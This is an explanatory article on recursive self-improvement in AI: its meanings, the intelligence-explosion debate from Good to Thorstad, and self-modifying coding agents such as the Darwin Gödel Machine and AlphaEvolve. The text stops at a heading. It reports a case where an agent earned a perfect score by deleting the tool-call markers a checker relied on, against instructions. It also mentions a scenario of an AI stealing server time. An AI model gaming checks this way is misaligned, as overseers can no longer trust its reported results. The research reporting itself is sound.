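# Recursive self-improvement in AI forecasting: whether AI can build its successors, and why the idea has displaced AGI as a milestone

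## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the idea that AI systems build better AI systems, which are then even better at building their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the present name in the 2000s. For decades the idea was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. It became a practical matter in 2025 and 2026, as Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies handed more and more of their programming and experiments to their own models. The term has spread, but people disagree about what it means. Some use it for something that already happens every day inside these companies, and others for an event that may never come. Distinguishing these uses requires some knowledge of how companies build AI models.

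### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, explains that the network works through examples during training, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does a little better. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

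To build a model, staff first collect and filter enormous quantities of text, code and images. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text, and picks up facts, grammar and a good deal of reasoning in the process. Post-training turns the network into something people can use. The model learns from examples of good answers and trains on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics or code that has to pass a test. This training makes the steps that led to a correct result more likely next time. Staff then evaluate the model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and look for dangerous abilities before release.

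Each finished model depends on many experiments. A big training run can take three months or more, so researchers first run smaller tests of ideas such as a different mix of data, a new arrangement of the layers, or a new kind of practice problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the other 90 percent.

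AI research, or AI R&D, includes both scientific and engineering work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work roughly by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, look for efficiency gains and build the simulated environments in which models practise. A model can take over most of the engineering while doing little of the science, and many disagreements about recursive self-improvement are about how much that would matter.

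AI companies use computing power, or "compute", in three ways. Training compute produces the final model, experimental compute runs the trials that come before it, and inference compute runs finished models for customers or the company's own staff. An automated researcher, if one existed, would be a finished model running on inference compute, and it would need experimental compute for its trials.

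How good a model gets depends on both chips and algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Broader estimates run from about threefold to tenfold a year. At threefold, a training run that occupies 900 chips today would need 300 next year and 100 the year after. In practice, companies usually keep using all 900 chips to train a better model.

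Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that more efficient inference would let an automated laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, while more efficient training would let it use those chips to produce more capable ones.

An AI agent is a model that acts in the world with limited human oversight. While a chatbot answers and then waits, an agent can open files, run programs, read the error messages and keep trying for hours. It does this through ordinary software wrapped around the model, called a scaffold or harness, which supplies standing instructions, tools and some form of memory. Anyone can rewrite a scaffold in minutes, but changing the model's weights requires training.

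### Five meanings of one term

In its widest sense, RSI covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, so the definition includes AI but doesn't distinguish it from other technologies.

In a narrower usage, the term means AI that speeds up AI research while people stay in charge. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this recursive self-improvement. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, uses the term for AI systems that "help train their successors". This usage still claims more than the widest one, because AI can help with research without saving time. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools made programmers slower.

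A month after the Axios report, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, set a much higher bar by applying the term to an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They added, "We are not there yet." According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (June 2026), from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. The two companies differ mostly in how they use the term, not on the facts. OpenAI was talking about partial automation and Anthropic about full automation, and the DeepLearning.AI article puts the share of code that models wrote or helped to write at about 80 percent in both companies.

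Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do every task in AI research at least as well as human staff, and at no greater cost. This definition concerns ability, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from use. A company whose models could do every task might still employ researchers because regulators required it or because habits change slowly.

Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which partial automation of AI research might not lead to full automation, even given a long time. AI could automate some activities, such as coding and running experiments, while the activities it cannot do limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. Or the work itself could grow, with researchers repeatedly finding that further progress requires some new contribution that AI can't yet make. AI research might then move very fast, but people would remain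 central to it.

The remaining two meanings describe the pace of progress rather than who does the work. The first is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human staff and computing power, stay fixed. This requires each improvement to make the next proportional improvement arrive sooner. If AI tools doubled the speed of research and it then stayed at that level, progress would be faster than before but no longer accelerating.

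Cunningham and colleagues express this as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the amount of new improvement per month that follows from a one percent increase in the current level of algorithmic efficiency. If a one percent higher level brings one percent more improvement per month, efficiency keeps growing at a steady percentage rate. The growth rate rises if it brings more than one percent and falls if it brings less. The elasticity includes every way that present efficiency affects future efficiency. Better algorithms make AI researchers more capable, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries to make.

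Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that condition. A laboratory with no human researchers can have an elasticity below one, and a laboratory where people still set the direction could have one above it, at least for a while. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion after the first machine more intelligent than any human, but whether automation leads to acceleration depends on the elasticity.

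"Intelligence explosion" has at least two current definitions. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities become infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. At ten times today's pace, for instance, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, but every quantity would stay finite. The argument that nothing physical can become infinite therefore doesn't rule out the acceleration that worries Chan and colleagues.

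Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't guarantee either kind of explosion, because it may be too gentle or may stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. If AI can improve only a process that accounts for half the cost of training, then even making that process free would only double overall efficiency. Gains are also limited when there is little room for improvement. For example, code that already gets 50 percent of the possible speed out of a chip can double its speed only once.

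Progress could even accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date. The philosopher Ord (2026) gives an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where AI capability, *A*, increases at a rate of *A* × log *A*. Its percentage growth rate is then log *A*, which rises with *A*, so progress always accelerates, yet *A* takes infinitely long to become infinite. In the simplest economic models, every accelerating curve ends in a singularity, but Ord's example shows that this results from assuming that the rate of increase is a fixed power of *A*.

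Ord also points out that whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. AI capability in general has no agreed unit. A claim that progress is "accelerating" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the measure, because efficiency, benchmark scores and economic output can change at different rates.

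Ord uses "RSI" very broadly, whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. This is sensible for a mathematical study because the same equations cover the whole range. In public argument it works badly, because people can mistake evidence that AI helps slightly for evidence that AI can build its successor on its own. Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid the problem by analysing self-sustaining acceleration instead. A simpler remedy is to keep the broad term and say each time whether the automation is partial or full.

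### What the "self" is

The RSI that AI companies describe is mostly a succession of different systems. In Ord's notation, AI₁ helps to create AI₂, which helps to create AI₃. When Claude, Anthropic's model, writes code for training a future Claude, its own weights don't change. The gains appear in another network, which may differ in size and internal design, and the company may retire the old one. The word "self" suggests a program that edits its own code until it is smarter. That can also happen, and Ord counts it as RSI too.

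Recursive self-improvement thus applies to a line of systems together with everything that produces them: chips, data, code, and for now human staff. Ord lists several ways an AI system could improve its successors. It could devise new manufacturing tools that yield faster chips, better chip designs for existing factories, or a cheaper or more effective pretraining process. It could also adjust its own weights or modify its own harness, and only these last two fit the picture of a program working on itself.

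### Four cases

The distinctions are easiest to check against examples. None of the four below is an intelligence explosion in either sense.

| Case | Contributes to its own improvement | AI speeds up AI research | AI builds its successor alone | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that run chip-design software | Yes | No, unless the software is AI | No | No |
| An agent that rewrites its own prompts and tools | Yes | Only if it works on AI research | No | Very unlikely |
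| A model that writes 90 percent of a company's code | Yes | Probably | No | Not on that evidence |
| A fully automated laboratory whose progress slows each year | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

Chan and colleagues use chips as their example of an old feedback loop, because chips have helped to design better chips for decades. But people did the designing, and steady progress in semiconductors, as in agriculture, has required ever more research effort. The elasticity stayed well below one despite the feedback loop.

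An agent that rewrites its own prompts and tools comes closest to the everyday image of self-improvement. It can complete a round of changes in seconds, but the model inside it does not change. Ord thinks such an agent might make some improvements but is very unlikely to take off, because the scaffold of prompts and tools is a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at AI research.

The third case is close to real life. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more on a broader count. Even at 90 percent, AI could be doing much less than nine tenths of the research. Suppose writing code takes up half of a research team's time, and AI does 90 percent of it instantly. The team still has 55 percent of its old work left, so it moves a little less than twice as fast.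 Anthropic has seen this effect. As models wrote more code, human review became the new bottleneck, and people still chose most of the goals.

The fully automated laboratory, where AI does all the work, fully meets Anthropic's June 2026 definition. If the elasticity is 0.8 and algorithmic efficiency takes one year to double the first time, the second doubling takes about 14 months and the tenth almost three and a half years. Ten doublings take around 20 years, compared with ten years at a steady rate. Chan and colleagues express the same threshold as a ratio, the returns to research effort, or *r*. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though no human is slowing the work. The laboratory's methods still end up a thousand times as efficient as they were at the start. It may also outperform a human laboratory throughout, or only match it at the same cost.

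Its owners could still make progress accelerate by buying more chips every year. Whether that counts as self-sustaining depends on where the money comes from. If it comes from investors, the acceleration depends on outside funding. If it comes from the laboratory's own models, Cunningham and colleagues treat the purchases as part of a larger loop, in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for compute, and the compute is used to build better AI.

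## The intelligence explosion argument and its first critics

The idea that machines could outgrow their makers is older than almost all the technology behind modern AI. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines had begun to think, they would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described how this could happen in 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject. People usually quote the version Good published in 1965.

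### Good's argument and its missing step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Written out in steps, his argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
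4. (Unstated.) Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to get.
5. Machine intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good skipped step 4, and an example in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), shows why Good needed it. Suppose a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

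Step 4 also leaves open how long each improvement takes. If every improvement is as easy as the last, intelligence grows at a steady percentage rate. The rate rises only if improvements get easier, and a steady rate could be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that at 2 percent a year a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

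Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, it would create still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales. He relied mainly on an analogy with evolution. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run experiments in their heads instead of trying everything out in the world. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would, he argued, bring another speedup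 of this kind. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He also said it might fail if hardware stopped improving because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work that further improvement required.

Vinge distinguished a mind that runs faster from one that thinks better, and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. Much early writing nevertheless relied on speed. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is a very pure form of step 4 because it assumes that every doubling requires the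 same amount of thought. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

Ord credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky. Thorstad recalls that Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible at that time. By 2013, Yudkowsky held that whether a very powerful AI was good or bad would depend strictly on its goals.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers made Good's paragraph into a formal argument. In his terms, "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. Each claim holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines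 not to continue.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce geniuses just by reproducing better. Chalmers argues that machine learning is different because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's argument relied on this premise without stating it, and Chalmers says it is probably the argument's most vulnerable point. The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If that requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation gains 10 percent, it will take 49 generations.

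Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He points out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to produce the computer while the average person produced nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability in the way Chalmers needs.

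### Returns on thinking about thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the hidden premise as a question about the return an AI gets from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He explained the possible answers by analogy with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The key number in that reaction was *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

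Yudkowsky sketched three cases for AI, which depend on *k*, the return an AI gets on its own improvements. If *k* is below 1, the AI's gains shrink rapidly, and a million copies of a genius accomplish little more than a single copy would. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually. If *k* is far above 1, the first system to get a sustained return on its own improvements quickly outpaces everyone else.

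The delay between generations matters as well. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's explosive case therefore requires an AI that can improve itself without waiting for new chip factories, for instance by rewriting its software or buying or stealing time on existing servers.

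He didn't claim to know *k*. His historical evidence was mixed, and he warned against picking the one precedent that suited a conclusion already reached.

### Bostrom's ratio, with numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes a "crossover" point after which much of the effort comes from the AI. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff (minutes, hours or days) or a moderate one (months or years) was more likely than a slower one.

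Thorstad gives the results of Bostrom's own worked example, and a simple set of assumptions reproduces them. Let intelligence start at 1 and let human engineers supply one unit of effort. On their own they double the system's intelligence every 18 months, which is growth of about 3.9 percent a month. At the crossover the AI adds effort equal to its own intelligence, so total effort is 2 and growth jumps to 7.7 percent a month. When intelligence reaches 2, effort is 3, and so on. Everything then depends on recalcitrance:

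| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance... | Intelligence doubles after | It grows a thousandfold after |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| rises in proportion | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

Intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months in the first row, which is Bostrom's case, but stays finite in the other two. In all three rows, the AI contributes effort in the same way and the first doubling takes roughly a year, so an observer could learn little from early results about which case applied.

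Bostrom used history to support his claim that recalcitrance falls. He supposed that computing systems had doubled in capacity about every 18 months while the effort behind them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

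That correction weakens the argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort behind each additional unit still fell enormously. With this milder fall in recalcitrance, intelligence in the model above still becomes infinite, in about 23 months instead of 18. Thorstad's other, more serious objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than transistor counts, which rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022 without making computers 33 million times as intelligent. If he is right, we can't infer how recalcitrance behaves from hardware trends.

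### Intelligence and its surroundings

Steps 2 and 3 of Good's argument assume that a better mind is enough to design a better machine. François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejected this in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and the environment currently limits what people can do more than their brains do. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with tools.

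Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of human intelligence from a chimpanzee's point of view. The reply was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded under an earlier name.

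Both sides can appeal to the fact that human brains have barely changed while science and technology have advanced enormously. Chollet takes this to suggest that progress comes mostly from civilisation rather than from individual brains. Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so history contains no test of what happens when a mind can. He is right that there has been no such test, but that is not evidence that the result would be explosive.

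Chalmers offers a way around the dispute over general intelligence. The argument needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities would then improve to the extent that they correlate with programming ability or with skill at building systems that have them. This answers Chollet's objection to the concept of general intelligence but not his objection about the environment, since an AI that programs superbly may still lack the equipment to test its ideas.

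### One machine or a whole economy

Good's "first ultraintelligent machine" is also a single machine that takes over the work of improvement. The economist Robin Hanson thought this unlikely, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in late 2008. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small contributions across an economy. Yudkowsky summarized the argument in 2013, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary as fair. In this summary, no single agent supplies more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and the arrival of human-level AI would not change that, so the world economy's contributions to AI research would outweigh any one system's work on itself.

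Hanson still expected dramatic change. In his models, the world economy doubled every month to every year, and even one doubling a year would make it grow a thousandfold in a decade. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson compared AI to earlier economic speedups such as the invention of agriculture, while Yudkowsky compared it to the origin of life and of human intelligence, because an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms directly, as no farmer or scientist had been able to do with their own brain.

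Neither picture fits 2026 very well. A handful of companies build frontier models, at enormous cost, so progress is more concentrated than Hanson's argument suggests. But their models rely on chips, data, code and staff from outside any one system.

Even dispersed progress could lead to an explosion. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a group of laboratories that learn from one another and shows that the group can amplify its own improvements even if no member could do so alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Gains at either laboratory would fade if it worked alone, but together the two produce 1.1 units of further improvement from each unit.

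### Whether improvement gets harder

The criticism of step 4 is harder to answer. Chollet observed that science progresses at a roughly linear pace even though researchers put more and more effort into it. Mind Matters (2018), a news and commentary site, reported that he expected intelligence to increase in the same way.

Yudkowsky had already conceded much of this. In 2013 he suspected that in many fields exponentially growing investment yields roughly constant progress each year. But he blamed social factors, which he thought reduced the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers joined. He also mentioned the alternative explanation that later science is harder. The difference matters for automated research because copies of an AI model might avoid some of the waste in human institutions, but they would face the same hard problems.

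Thorstad takes the second view. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that this decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so replacing the people with machines won't stop it.

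He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. The chess evidence is weaker than it seems, because the usual rating scale is logarithmic and makes exponential improvement look linear. Chess programs also improved because human programmers wrote better software. Yudkowsky reports that Deep Rybka 3, a later program, scored about 500 rating points above IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power.

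Thorstad's remaining objections concern limits. A single process that is hard to speed up can hold back all the others, and energy, capital and the size of atoms constrain chips. He cites a well-known 1960 model that projected an infinite world population in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. Such failures show that fast growth need not last, but not how soon it will stop. Ord points out that a curve can describe a long stretch of growth well and still fail near its end. Even an explosion that stopped after a hundredfold improvement would transform AI.

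Because the hypothesis is so extraordinary, Thorstad wants equally strong evidence before anyone gives it much credence. He says less against a short burst, and grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and a co-author build on this concession in *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent critics. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for safety. That seems a fair answer to Thorstad, but it gives up much of what made Good's claim remarkable.

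### What nobody had measured

By this stage the dispute depended on numbers that neither side knew. The first was how much each better AI helps research, compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. Burtsev writes this as *χa*/*σ*, where *a* is the boost to research productivity from a small gain in AI capability, *χ* is the share of that boost that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and *σ* is how much harder the next gain has become. Suppose better AI would make research 10 percent more productive and half of that survives. If the remaining problems have become 4 percent harder, the ratio is 1.25 and successive gains get larger, but if they have become 6 percent harder, the ratio is 0.83 and the gains get smaller.

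Good could not estimate any of these quantities. Burtsev notes that benchmarks now measure parts of the loop, but they don't yet show how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later development. Ord adds that many recent models track computational efficiency instead of intelligence because intelligence is hard to measure. These models describe growth in the supply of AI labour more than growth in intelligence.

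The second unknown was what research needs besides intelligence. In Good's argument, intelligence is the only input. Chalmers mentions energy and money only as possible obstacles, and expects AI+ systems to find more of both. In Yudkowsky's most explosive scenario, the AI gets extra hardware from existing servers and later orders custom proteins by email. Modern AI research uses most of its computing power for experiments. A cleverer researcher can choose better experiments but still has to wait for them to run.

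## Programs that improve their own code

The most literal form of recursive self-improvement is a program that rewrites its own code. Such programs now exist, and they are small enough for researchers to measure what Good and his critics had to guess: how much each round of changes improves the program, and whether the improved program is better at making the next improvement.

### Proof before every change

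In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest design, a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other generates possible rewrites of the machine's code and searches for proofs about them, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function. The utility function is a formula for the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. When the second program proves that making a rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, even if it replaces the proof searcher.

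A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof must also show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Utility covers the machine's whole future, so the proof must also account for how the rewrite affects all later ones. A change that raised performance today but ruined the machine's ability to improve would normally fail this test.

Some of these proofs are easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make. But Kurt Gödel, the logician the machine is named after, showed that any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must therefore ignore some good rewrites because it cannot prove they are useful. A real machine must also ignore those it cannot prove useful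 in the time it has.

Requiring proof that a change will help rules out nearly every change of interest in modern AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how its model was trained. Nobody knows how to prove which will happen, but anyone can find out by running the agent with the tool.

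### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with an experiment. It starts from one simple coding agent, with a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Following a fixed, hand-written procedure, the parent studies the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one change to its code.
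3. The parent writes the change into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as the best one, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a higher one later. The best agent's ancestry included two such drops. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, the full system rose from 20 percent to 50 percent over 80 rounds. A version that always built on the top scorer reached 39.7 percent, and one that kept only its latest working agent reached 23 percent.

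The improvements were in the agent's scaffold, while the model inside it, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. The final agent could view and replace particular lines instead of whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made every modification. That version reached 39 percent, so ordinary search by a fixed improver accounts for about 19 of the 30 points gained and self-improvement for the other 11. In the full system, 51 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent with the fixed improver. These results are modest evidence that agents that code better are also better at improving agents when the improvements are changes to code.

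The gains partly carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. But on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, a scaffold evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent. The loop probably finds some changes that are good engineering for any model and others that compensate for a particular model's weaknesses.

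In a side experiment, an agent gamed its evaluation. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run instead of running the test, and the team asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. The agent's code marked every real tool call in the log, and a checker looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would reveal a made-up call. After two modifications, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been told to leave them alone. The checker then found no made-up calls, but the problem remained. The team had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and saw more of this behaviour when the code was not hidden.

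### Choosing and building better improvers

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents with higher scores are better at producing improved agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine drops this assumption and rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, according to a survey of such systems in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the descendants' performance exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the program has to estimate that performance from the descendants it has tested.

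In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), agents have more evidence for each rewrite because they compare their own attempts at several tasks, or compare an attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the archive. The results show that a fixed model can have a lot of unused ability. Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 percent, above that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.

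The hand-written procedure in step 2 was still a limit, because the agents could not edit it and it suited only coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications into a single program that can rewrite both. They evolved it on two jobs, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. Then they froze the evolved modifier and gave it the new job of producing agents that grade answers to mathematical olympiad problems.

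In 50 rounds, the evolved modifier produced graders with a score of 0.63, while the original modifier stayed at 0. The zero makes the contrast look larger than it is, since the starting agent failed partly by giving answers in the wrong format. But transferring only the modifier gave a score of 0.62, while transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.10, so the skill that carried over was skill at improving. For instance, the evolved modifier had built a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had failed.

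This skill did not clearly compound. When the team let the whole program keep rewriting itself for 200 rounds on the grading job, a transferred program reached 0.64 and one starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred program did reach a similar score sooner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

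### Improving one part of training

The same loop can work on any program a computer can score, including the software that trains AI models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators score the results, and the models draw on a database of earlier programs for their next proposals.

Google used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. It found a new scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing power. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming Google AI chip. And it made a kernel, a small routine that runs constantly during training, 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, or about a day on a three-month run.

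The two figures imply that this kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts because of limits like this.

AlphaEvolve helps to train the Gemini models it runs on, so it contributes to its own improvement, but only weakly. Finishing training 1 percent sooner doesn't make a Gemini model better at writing code. Google has to use the time saved for something that does, such as a longer training run or more experiments.

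People also did much of the work of setting up and correcting these searches. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In the safety research described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers ran a small search, saw that results on fresh data lagged behind the score the search was optimising, worked out why, and ran it again on a larger scale.

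In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler script called autoresearch. A person writes a page of directions, and a coding agent then edits the file that defines and trains a small language model. According to the blog techntrek (2026), the agent can change the model's design and training method but not the data loading or the scoring. Each trial lasts five minutes and produces a single score for how well the model predicts text. The script keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise reverts it. It runs about 100 trials a night.

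Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. The blogger adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that the time limit tunes the results to one chip. A more basic limitation is that the agent's model improves a separate, small model that never takes over the editing, so autoresearch automates part of AI research without any self-improvement.

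### A loop that improves research agents

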